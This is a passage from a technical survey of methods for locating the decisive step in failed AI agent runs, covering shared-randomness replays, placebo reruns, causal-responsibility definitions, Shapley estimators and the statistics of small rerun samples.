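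Even when a rerun has the same luck as the original run, an effect of 0 doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. With the same luck it would reverse any value, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition handles this case by holding the tool call at its actual value, which makes the outcome depend on the retrieval. Mahale calls the same calculation the "direct effect" and gets a change of 0.25.

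### Reusing the random numbers

To rerun the agent with the same randomness, we need the random numbers from the original run. In the Gumbel-max method described earlier, the sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Developers who control the sampler can save these numbers and reuse them after changing the help page.

If nobody saved them, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give a way to draw numbers that fit the observed text. For each position in the text:

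1. Compute the model's score for every possible token.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared.
3. Draw totals for all the other tokens, keeping each below the first.
4. Subtract the scores from the totals, which leaves the random numbers.

Each repetition gives a different set of numbers that could have produced the text, so the answer is a probability, like the one half above. The procedure requires the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, which ordinary agent logs do not contain.

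In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) change one decision in a complete run of a search agent and reuse the original run's random numbers for every later turn. A single seed for the whole run would not work, because if the new search query were one token longer, every later token would get the number meant for the next one. They therefore assign the numbers by turn, line and position in the line, so the numbers in the two runs match again from the next line. The tools have to be deterministic or cached.

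Shared draws also help people who only want averages. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) notes that shared and independent draws give the same average effect but different variance. With independent draws, the number of reruns needed to detect an effect of size $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$. Surio and colleagues prove that with shared draws it can grow in proportion to $1/\Delta$, as long as the change rarely makes the outcome move in the opposite direction. Halving the effect then doubles the number of reruns instead of quadrupling it. In their experiments, the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%.

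A verdict on a single run still depends on how we model the randomness. In the refund example, Gumbel-max and the ranking of luck both give a chance of one half that the agent would still have paid, but other sampling mechanisms with the same two percentages give chances anywhere from 0 to one half. We can't find out which is right by drawing more samples. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible, and defend Gumbel-max as simple and long used in research on decisions. If the server actually sampled with Gumbel-max and saved the random numbers, the answer is a fact about that server and doesn't depend on our choice of model.

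Sharing random numbers also keeps two texts identical only while the model's probabilities stay close. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of tokens. According to *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), the chance that they produce different tokens from the same random numbers is between $d$ and $2d/(1+d)$. This chance is small for one token but accumulates over many. If $d$ is 0.001 at each of 500 positions, a bound derived by Surio and colleagues guarantees only that the two texts have at least a 37% chance of being identical.

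An intervention worth testing will often change the probabilities much more than that. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated its earlier sentences with the same random numbers. In one sentence, a visitor who had been looking at the museum's artwork was now exploring the city's sights. Once two runs diverge like this, it is unclear what it means to reuse the same random number for the third word of a message that now says something else. Surio and colleagues prove that their average estimates remain unbiased however badly the runs match, but this does not help with a claim about one run. Developers usually cannot control a hosted model's random numbers, so they have to rely on repeated fresh draws.

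## Testing one step by replacing it and rerunning the agent

Once a developer can restore a run, she can test a suspected step by putting something else in its place and letting the agent continue. Because the agent's choices are partly random, she also needs to know how often it would have recovered without her help. Canale and Soulis use this procedure:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the moment just before step $t$.
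2. Carry out a replacement action $a'$ instead of the agent's own action $a_t$, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue alone to the end, and check whether it completed the task. Do this $k$ times.
4. Restore the same moment again, repeat the original action $a_t$, and let the agent continue from there, also $k$ times. These are the placebo reruns.
5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

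$$\text{causal repair} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{placebo}}}{k}$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is the number of continuations that succeed after the replacement, and $s_{\text{placebo}}$ is the number that succeed after the original action. Canale and Soulis set $k$ to 5. The result is in percentage points and ranges from −100 to +100.

### Why reruns need a placebo

An agent that failed once may succeed simply because it gets another try. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and they discarded runs that often recovered when restarted. As a placebo, they picked a random step in each of the 62 remaining runs and repeated the agent's own action there. The agent still succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations. Without the placebo, a researcher could have credited those successes to a useless diagnosis.

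A successful run can also fail by chance when it is repeated. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs of systems of several cooperating agents, three times each, with the same settings and a temperature of 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

A rerun can pass the final check without fixing anything. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted didn't contain the observations. A rerun didn't have them either, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted that answer.

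### A failed refund run

In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent in a simulated online shop took 44 steps to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the last refund, of 2.66 euros, at step 42. It sent the customer an e-mail at step 43 and declared the job finished at step 44. The automatic check found nothing wrong with the refunds and objected only to the e-mail. Thirteen language models then read the log, and each proposed one replacement action. These were the results:

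| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a different e-mail (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different e-mail (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |

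The model that chose step 42 replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. The agent could not take the money back, so every continuation failed. The placebo shows that the replacement did harm. Without the placebo, a success rate of 0 out of 5 could also have meant that the run was already bound to fail.

The placebo at step 42 also provides five new attempts at step 43, because the agent had to write its e-mail again after repeating the refund of 2.66 euros. Three of these attempts succeeded. Repeating the original e-mail led to one success, and sending a corrected e-mail led to five. It seems the agent could write an acceptable e-mail but happened to write a poor one, though five reruns are weak evidence for this.

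Looking up an order at step 34 also helped, although the check found no fault that began there. Canale and Soulis warn that an intervention can work without being at the root cause. If an agent doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, we can make the run succeed by having it read the policy or by correcting the payment, and their score gives credit for both.

They also require each replacement to be a single tool call, and the software deletes free-text reasons and shortens other text before the agent continues. Without these limits, a diagnosing model could write the whole solution into a message to the agent, and almost any early step would then look decisive.

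### Corrected actions and fresh draws

The replacement can be a corrected action chosen by a person or another model, or it can be a fresh draw, in which the same agent makes the decision again. *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah's tool, uses fresh draws to assign blame. To find the decisive mistake in a failed run, *AgenTracer* (2025) replaces actions using guidance from an oracle, a source that gives the right action. Its collection of more than 2,000 failed runs also includes runs with planted faults.

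A corrected action tests whether a fix exists at this step, while a fresh draw tests whether the agent's decision here made a difference, given how the agent normally behaves. Suppose an agent always trusts the policy page it has read, and so issues the wrong refund every time. A fresh draw at the payment step will never prevent the refund, but forcing the agent to refuse always will. A developer who used only fresh draws would therefore miss the mistakes the agent makes most consistently.

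Corrected actions have the opposite weakness, since they can rescue a run at a step where the agent did nothing wrong, as the lookup at step 34 did. When a correction fails, we learn only that this correction doesn't work. The two lookups at step 34 differed only in the order number, yet one scored +60 and the other +20.

Neither test is the Halpern-Pearl test, even though all of them ask what would have happened if a step had been different:

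| | Halpern-Pearl (2015 version) | Corrected action | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the step | Any value that prevents the failure | A value that somebody proposes | Whatever the agent chooses, possibly the same action |
| Random draws after the step | Same as in the original run | New | New |
| Other steps | May stay at their actual values | Free to change | Free to change |
| Answer | Yes or no, about this run | A success rate | A success rate |

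Both replay tests let the other steps change, which makes them probabilistic but-for tests. They can miss a cause that has a backup, such as the outdated refund page when the index holds a second copy. The Halpern-Pearl test detects this cause because it can hold the backup at the value it had in the original run.

### Which step was decisive?

Researchers often look for the decisive step of a failed run, but they define it differently. The following table shows an invented six-step run in which the agent succeeds if the shop doesn't pay a late refund. For each step, one column gives the agent's success rate if it decides again at that step, and another gives its success rate if it repeats its original action and then continues, as in a placebo rerun.

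| Step | What the agent does | Success with a fresh draw | Success with placebo | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the outdated policy, although the search also listed the current one | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | Concludes that the order qualifies | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| 4 | Confirms the customer's identity | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 5 | Pays the refund | 15% | 0% | 15 |
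| 6 | Writes to the customer | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The placebo rate at each step equals the fresh-draw rate at the next, because both start from the same history.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When collection. It defines the step to blame as the earliest mistake whose correction turns the failure into a success. Here that is step 2, since an agent that opened the current policy could have refused the refund. The definition assumes that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". An annotator therefore imagines that everything after the correction goes well, but in a rerun the agent might make a new mistake.

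In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which presents the TraceElephant benchmark, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. This is step 5, because the agent can still change its decision until then. Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still rescues the run, which is also step 5.

With unlimited reruns, these two rules always agree if the agent could have succeeded at the start. Let $V_t$ be the probability of success after the first $t$ steps of the recorded run. Once $V_t$ is 0, it stays at 0, because any successful continuation from a later point would also have been possible earlier. If a continuation counts as feasible whenever the agent has any chance of producing it, Chen and colleagues choose the step at which $V_t$ first becomes 0. A fresh draw at step $t$ starts from the first $t-1$ steps, so it succeeds with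 probability $V_{t-1}$. The latest step at which a fresh draw can succeed is therefore the same step.

If the agent has no chance at the start, Chen and colleagues' definition gives step 1 and Shah's rule gives no step. *Before the Fall* identifies such cases by comparing the failure rate after part of a run with the failure rate from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures by small open models, 5 failed from the start, 13 became likely to fail only partway through, and 7 were unstable under replay.

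Shah's rule may stop too early when reruns are limited. It requires a confidence interval that excludes zero, which takes about four successes in 20 reruns of a step. In the invented run, step 4 (an identity check that did no harm) and step 5 each have a 35% chance of reaching four successes. The rule would therefore choose step 5 in about 35% of analyses, step 4 in 23% and step 3 in 42%.

One successful continuation proves that failure was not yet inevitable, but no number of failed continuations can prove that it was. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore declare a point of no return when they have 95% confidence that the success rate from there on is below 15%. If all 24 reruns from a point fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 10%, which meets this criterion.

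Shen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in the success rate. In the invented run this is step 3, where the agent concludes that the order qualifies. The drop equals the fresh-draw rate at a step minus the placebo rate there, so it measures how much worse the agent's actual decision was than its average decision. In one of their real examples, a coding agent ran a search command at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of a program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that command and in none of 32 from just after it.

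These definitions suit different purposes. At step 2, the shop could improve how the agent reads search results, while step 5 is the last point at which a check could stop the payment. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issues a refund. But with enough reruns, Shah's own rule chooses that step unless payment follows automatically from the decision, leaving the agent no chance of backing out at the last moment.

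Chen and colleagues add a principle to their formal definition. If one agent invents a fact and another is responsible for checking facts, they count the checker's failure to catch it as the decisive step. This makes sense when the aim is to decide which agent to improve. But it depends on what each agent is supposed to do, and a rerun can't show that.

### Repair rates

CausalFlow, the tool by Bonagiri and colleagues, uses corrected actions. A language model writes three alternatives for each step of a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them leads to success. Among the alternatives that work, CausalFlow keeps the one closest to the original wording. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The table compares it with two simpler methods, in which a model criticizes its own answer and writes a new one without testing any particular step:

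| Benchmark | How CausalFlow found the new outcome | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | predicted it | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | ran the code | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Web questions (SealQA) | predicted it | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | predicted it | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | 6.7% |

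CausalFlow beat the simpler methods on the three benchmarks where a language model predicted the outcome of the rerun. On the only benchmark where CausalFlow executed the altered run, Self-Refine repaired almost twice as large a share of failures. (The published counts for that benchmark are inconsistent, because 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than its 947 problems.) Bonagiri and colleagues point out that CausalFlow's successful edits were smaller. Smaller edits make it easier to locate a mistake, because a completely rewritten answer doesn't show what was wrong with the old one.

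On arithmetic, CausalFlow's repairs only recovered the accuracy lost by making steps testable. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its reasoning in a structured format, which lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs raised it back to 88.1%.

Counting a step as responsible when any of three alternatives works also makes false alarms more likely. If the outcome-predicting model wrongly predicts success one time in ten, and its errors are independent, about 27% of harmless steps will appear responsible. CausalFlow has two more models review each attribution, but they only read and don't run anything.

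Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, does execute its reruns. It records every response from the models and tools, restarts the agents, feeds them the recorded responses up to a chosen point, and then lets them continue live. The tests covered 536 failures on web tasks:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
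| Rerun with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

SymTrace uses fixed rules and a language model to find suspicious steps by their symptoms, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error. It then gives the agents an instruction that matches the symptom. Its repair rate is about three times that of unguided reruns, with a third as many attempts, so chance can't explain most of the repairs. However, the interventions at random steps didn't include evidence about symptoms, so, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from giving useful advice.

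Giving the same advice at the wrong step would help separate these effects. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. It inserts a repair message at the suspected step, replays the run, and uses any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model. Canale and Soulis write that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including REFLECT, reports a paired placebo. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, however, REFLECT has both placebo and wrong-step controls. The main reruns used temperature 0 and the controls used 0.2, so chance played a larger part in the controls.

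Agents that get stuck often make a new plan, so one log can contain several attempts, each with its own mistake. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the log wherever the agents replan and proposes a mistake for each attempt. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and reruns the system. This rescued 18% of failures on one set of web and file tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent framework. Because several different edits could each rescue the same run, Ma and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to look for a single responsible step.

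DoVer also checks whether the agents followed the edited instruction. If they followed it and still failed, the result counts against the diagnosis. If they ignored it, the rerun can't show whether the proposed change would have worked. Under this rule, Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute only 30–60% of their diagnoses. Without this check, a developer would reject some correct diagnoses because the agents ignored the fix.

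Rerunning suspected steps doesn't always improve a diagnosis by much. Chen and colleagues tested a diagnosing model with the full log alone, then with the log and the ability to rerun steps it suspected. Its agreement with human annotators on the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by about seven runs out of 220. The annotators had chosen those steps by reading, so some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

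The reverse experiment is to damage a step in a run that succeeded. In *VERSE* (2026), 35.7% of 3,868 such tests on 297 successful runs made the run fail. The rate was 44–50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but only 6.7% for faults in the agent's context. An obvious mistake in a log is therefore often harmless. The true effect of the faults may be smaller than 35.7%, because some successful runs fail when rerun undamaged.

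### How little five reruns can establish

The corrected e-mail succeeded in 5 of 5 reruns and the placebo in 1 of 5. To see how easily chance could produce this, suppose that the e-mail made no difference and that 6 of the 10 reruns were going to succeed anyway. There are 210 ways to choose which 6 those are. In 5 of them, all five reruns with the new e-mail succeed, along with one placebo rerun. In another 5, the result is equally lopsided the other way. The probability of a result this extreme is therefore

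$$p = \frac{5 + 5}{210} \approx 0.048$$

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if $p$ is below 0.05, so the largest effect in the refund run only just qualifies. The lookup at step 34 and the harmful refund at step 42 each gave 3 of 5 against 0 of 5, in opposite directions. For both, $p$ is about 0.17, which is not significant. We have good reason to think that a wrong refund does harm, but it comes from knowing the shop's rules, not from this test.

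| Successes out of 5 | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 against 1 | 0.048 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.048 |
| 5 against 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 against 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 against 1 | 0.21 |

With five reruns on each side, the only significant results are the first three in the table and the same three with the sides swapped. If a replacement raised the true success rate from 20% to 60%, which would be an excellent fix, this test would detect it only about one time in seven. A reasonable chance of detecting it would require nearly 30 reruns on each side.

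Canale and Soulis can use only five reruns because they average over 62 failed runs. When they kept only one of the five, a diagnosing model's average score changed by about 3 points. A developer with one failed run has no other failed runs to average over.

Testing every step makes false positives more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless step, then testing 44 harmless steps will flag at least one of them about 90% of the time. With five reruns, Fisher's test has a lower false positive rate, at most about 2% per step, because so few results count as significant. Over 44 harmless steps, the chance of at least one false positive can still reach about 60%.

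The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/44, or about 0.001. Five reruns on each side can't meet that threshold, since even 5 against 0 gives 0.008. Each side needs at least seven reruns, and with seven, only 7 against 0 would be significant. Testing the whole run this way would take 616 continuations.

A developer can save reruns by testing fewer steps. Shen and colleagues first ran 8 continuations at every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then narrowed down the places where the success rate fell most. They increased the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the largest drop. This still took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 to check the steps that other models had blamed.

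They then simulated their procedure using success rates from the measured runs, where they knew which step had the largest drop. It found the exact step in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. With 32 reruns, each measured success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a drop of 30 points is easy to notice, but two drops of similar size are hard to rank.

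Choosing the step with the best result also tends to exaggerate its effect, because that result was probably partly luck. Shen and colleagues met a similar problem when they selected points at which starting again looked better than continuing. Their earlier data predicted that 45% of fresh starts would succeed. In 240 new runs, 39% did, though the gap is small enough to be chance. After picking a step, a developer should run new reruns and estimate the fix's benefit from those alone.

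## Failures that need several steps or have no decisive step

Testing one step at a time can only find a repair if correcting one step is enough. Canale and Soulis had 13 models propose single corrections for 62 failed runs, and in 5 of those runs no proposed correction led to success. They note that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so correcting one leaves the others in place. But these 5 runs may also have had a simple repair that no model proposed.

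### A late refund and a short refund

Here are two invented failures of the shop's support agent, with two mistakes in each.

- **Late refund.** The agent reads the outdated policy page. It then skips the approval step, where a supervisor would have rejected the refund. The money goes out only because the agent made both mistakes.
- **Short refund.** The shop owes a customer 40 dollars and a written confirmation. The agent pays 30 dollars and then sends the confirmation to the wrong address. Either mistake alone would fail the task.

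Suppose that the agent repeats any mistake we don't correct.

| | Late refund | Short refund |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nothing | fails | fails |
| Correct only the first mistake | succeeds | fails |
| Correct only the second mistake | succeeds | fails |
| Correct both | succeeds | succeeds |
| **Degree of responsibility of each mistake** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Shapley value of each mistake** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

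The two refunds have the same form as the two forests, so the values are the same. It took both mistakes to make the one refund late, just as it took both lightning and the match to start the fire in the wet forest. Either mistake alone was enough to make the other refund short, just as either lightning or the match was enough to start the fire in the dry forest.

A developer who tests single steps will find both mistakes in the late refund and neither in the short refund. The "causal responsibility scores" of Bonagiri and colleagues have the same limitation because, despite their name, they come from changing single steps. Shapley values reveal the mistakes in both runs but don't show whether correcting one is enough. The degree of responsibility does show this, although a value of 1/2 doesn't identify the other step to correct.

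The logs alone can't settle the question, because each shows two mistakes followed by a failure. *VERSE* proves more generally that reanalyzing the same record adds no evidence about which of two causes is the real one, while running a draft repair can add some.

### Causal Agent Replay's Shapley estimator

Shah noticed that single-step tests give misleading totals for failures like the late refund, and added a Shapley estimator to Causal Agent Replay. It works as follows:

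1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Let the agent redraw every step, and measure how often the run fails.
3. Hold the first step in the order at its original action, redraw the rest, and measure again. Credit that step with the rise in the failure rate. Then hold the next step as well, and so on.
4. Do the same with the order reversed, then with new random orders until the budget runs out, and average each step's credits.

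The estimator measures a combination again each time it comes up. Reusing the earlier result would save reruns but make the averages look more certain than they are. Even one order of 66 steps takes 67 × 5 = 335 runs, with five reruns per measurement.

Shah checked the estimator on a synthetic three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. Their sum was 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

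We can reproduce the exact values. The total is $1 - q^2$, where $q$ is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so $q = 0.3$. The run fails 9% of the time if we redraw both steps, 30% if we hold one at its original action, and always if we hold both. Each step's value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\bigr] = 0.455$$

Single-step tests give larger numbers. Redrawing the first step, which also redraws the second, lowers the failure rate by 0.91, while redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.70. These sum to 1.61, which Shah calls double-counting. That criticism is fair if we want to divide the failure between the steps, but 0.91 and 0.70 correctly measure how much a fresh attempt at each step would help.

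The check shows that the program computes Shapley values correctly in a small model with a known structure. It does not test the program on real failures, where keeping a late step's original action may make no sense once the earlier steps have changed.

Redrawing steps doesn't remove the ambiguity between the two refunds either. Suppose that either mistake is enough for failure and that each redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing both steps then gives a failure rate of 51%, and each step's Shapley value is 0.245. If failure instead requires both mistakes and each redrawn step goes wrong about 71% of the time, the Shapley values are the same.

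These cases differ in their failure rate when one step is held and the other is redrawn, which is 100% in the first case and 71% in the second. The estimator measures this rate, but averaging hides it in the final values, so a developer should also look at the rates for suspicious pairs.

### What it costs to test pairs

The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark have 66 steps on average. A 66-step run has 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 pairs of steps, so testing each pair five times would take 10,725 continuations. Testing each triple five times would take 228,800. These figures assume one replacement per step. With three, testing the pairs would take nine times as many continuations.

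Five reruns would also be too few. With the significance threshold adjusted for 2,145 tests, Fisher's exact test requires at least ten reruns with the two corrections and ten without. With ten of each, only 10 successes against 0 would be significant.

**Dependency graphs.** Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for all the minimal repairs of a run, meaning sets of corrections that rescue it and contain no smaller set that does. The late refund has two minimal repairs with one correction each, and the short refund has one with two corrections. (The terminology is confusing here. Li and colleagues use "AND" for failures like the short refund, which need both repairs, while Shah uses it for failures like the late refund, which need both mistakes.)

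The GCJR method uses a graph of which messages influenced which. It discards messages that could not have affected the failure and tests the rest one at a time. It then tests pairs, but only if the two messages come from different agents, neither influenced the other, and both fed into a later step. It also skips any pair containing a message whose correction was enough by itself.

The main test used 90 simulated workflows, in equal numbers with one mistake, two mistakes that both needed correcting, and two mistakes of which either could be corrected:

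| Method | All minimal repairs found, when both corrections are needed | All minimal repairs found, all workflows | Average replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every single message and every pair | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| Test single messages | 0% | 67% | 10.7 |
| Take the two highest Shapley values | 100% | 33% | 3,285.3 |
| GCJR | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |

The Shapley method always returns a pair, so it is right only when both corrections are needed. In another 24 cases with four agents built on a small language model, GCJR again found every repair, using 10 model calls instead of 21.

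These results depend on favorable conditions. Li and colleagues planted the mistakes themselves and had the correct messages ready to insert. When they hid 10% of the graph's links, GCJR's success rate fell from 100% to 55%. GCJR also returned no answer for 30 other workflows in which one mistake came downstream of the other. In a run by a single agent that reads its whole history, every step can influence the next, so GCJR would have no eligible pair to test.

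**Group tests.** We can correct every suspected step at once, then withdraw the corrections one by one, restoring any correction without which the run fails. This is delta debugging applied to repairs, and for 66 suspects it needs 67 tests instead of the 2,145 needed to test every pair. For the short refund, both corrections remain at the end. For the late refund, only one remains, and we have to search again without that correction to learn that the other would also have worked. Someone also has to write 66 corrections that make sense together, which in practice limits the method to a short list of suspects.

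The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a related method, ContextCite, which removes random subsets of a model's context and fits a linear formula that predicts the effect of each part. Liu and Li write that removing combinations reveals redundancy and synergy that single removals miss. The outcomes for each combination do reveal this, but the fitted formula may not. If we fit a linear formula to the four outcomes in the refund table, each correction gets a weight of 1/2 in both failures, so the weights don't distinguish the two failures.

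The responsibility thresholds used for circuits also apply here. Once a developer has tested each step alone and every pair of steps, any step she has not identified as a cause has a responsibility of at most 1/3, at least for the replacements she tried.

### Methods from image classification

Tools that explain image classifiers approximate the degree of responsibility without access to any equations. One of them, ReX, hides parts of a picture, reruns the classifier, and repeats this in finer detail on the parts with the highest responsibility. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) adapts ReX to true-or-false inputs and compares the responsibility values from this version, B-ReX, with the exact ones.

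On formulas where making an input true can sometimes make the result false, B-ReX identified the most responsible inputs in 75% of cases with three inputs and 38% with ten. A tool based on Shapley values did so in 40% and 15%. Part of this lead comes from scoring both tools on responsibility, which Shapley values are not meant to approximate. The drop in B-ReX's accuracy as the number of inputs grew is more worrying for anyone diagnosing a 66-step run.

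These tools also assume that the inputs are causally independent, meaning that changing one pixel does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, prove that under this and a few other conditions, if a minimal set of inputs guarantees the output, that set includes part of an actual cause. They also show that this result can fail when one variable depends on another.

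Suppose an agent copies "60 days" from a help page into its notes, and pays if "60 days" appears in either place. Setting the notes to "60 days" guarantees the payment. But the notes are not part of any actual cause, because changing the page also changes the notes and so prevents the payment, while changing only the notes does not prevent it.

The steps of a run depend on each other, so the items in an agent's context at one decision are a better fit, because we can edit each item without changing the others. Before the payment, for example, we could hide different combinations of help pages and customer messages and see whether the model still pays. Each test takes one model call instead of a full continuation, and hiding combinations would reveal a second copy of the outdated page.

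### Several agents acting in turn

When several agents share a job, a developer may want to assign a degree of responsibility to each agent rather than each step. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) define one in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They use a standard model in which agents act over several rounds and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's responsibility is the largest possible value of $m/k$, where $m$ is the number of that agent's own actions in a cause and $k$ is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. If one agent had underpaid the customer and another had misaddressed the confirmation, and neither had seen the other's work, each would have responsibility 1/2.

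Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. Suppose an agent opens the outdated page at step 2 and confirms the customer's identity at step 4. If we stop it from opening the page at step 2, it opens the page at step 4 instead. We have to control both steps to prevent the refund, so the but-for test includes the harmless identity check in the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the altered run. At step 4 the agent would have had different information, so the identity check becomes part of the contingency instead of the cause.

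This agent's responsibility is then 1/2, because an action that we have to hold in place counts as a change. An agent that would not have tried the page again has responsibility 1. It seems wrong for an agent to be less responsible because it is more inclined to repeat a mistake. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a version that leaves the agent's own actions in the contingency out of $k$, which gives both agents a responsibility of 1.

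The rule about information works badly for a single language model that reads its whole history. Changing any step alters its input at every later step, so a cause can contain only the earliest step we change. For the short refund, the cause would be the underpayment alone, although the misaddressed confirmation was also enough to fail the task. The definition suits teams of agents that each receive only their own part of the work.

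To see how many causes a failure can have, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game in which teams bid for prizes. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, two teammates took ten actions between them. They could have won by changing those actions in 19 different minimal ways, so it makes little sense to look for a single decisive move. The search considered at most four changes at a time, because changing more actions would produce a game very different from the one played.

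*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced that exhaustive search with a tree search that concentrates on promising changes and skips any set of changes that contains a smaller set already found to work. In a ten-round card game, the tree search always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. For an agent that takes 66 steps per run, 420,000 steps would still be about 6,400 complete runs.

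These figures also assume that the random draws behind the original game are known. When the program had to infer them from the record, its answers were within 0.25 of the true values in more than three quarters of runs. An error of 0.25 is larger than the difference between responsibilities of 1/2 and 1/3, and more computation would not have removed the error.

### Failures without a clear onset

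The replays in *Before the Fall* showed that some runs don't go wrong at any particular point. The paper defines the onset of a failure as the end of the minimal failing prefix, which is the shortest opening part of a run that raises the failure rate by at least a chosen margin.

The study used 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, e-mail and inventory. Besides the natural failures, it examined runs with planted "soft" faults, which alter the evidence, the agent's memory or the arguments of a tool call without directly breaking a rule.

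| | Natural failures | Runs with soft faults |
|---|---|---|
| Onset partway through the run | 13 | 7 |
| Failed from the start | 5 | 20 |
| Unstable under replay | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

With only 25 natural failures, the true share with an onset partway through could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The observed share was lower among the runs with soft faults, although the researchers had planted a fault in every one. A method that always names a step would have given an unsupported answer for 12 of the natural failures and 43 of the runs with soft faults.

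What a diagnosis should report therefore depends on what the reruns show:

| Result of the reruns | What to report |
|---|---|
| The failure rate rises sharply at one step | The step, the failure rates before and after it with their uncertainty, and a correction that works |
| Any of several corrections works alone | All of them, so that the developer can choose the easiest to make permanent |
| Only a combination of corrections works | The whole combination, and the results of making each correction alone |
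| The agent fails about as often from the start | No step, only the success rate from the start and the number of attempts |
| The results vary too much to locate an onset | No step, only the rates measured so far and the number of reruns |

More reruns may reveal an onset in an unstable run. Failure from the start doesn't prove that the task is beyond the agent. An agent that always underpays and always misaddresses the confirmation will fail from every point in the run, even if one of the mistakes is corrected. A developer should try correcting both in the same run before giving up on the agent.

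## Separating faults of the model, the scaffold, the tools and the environment

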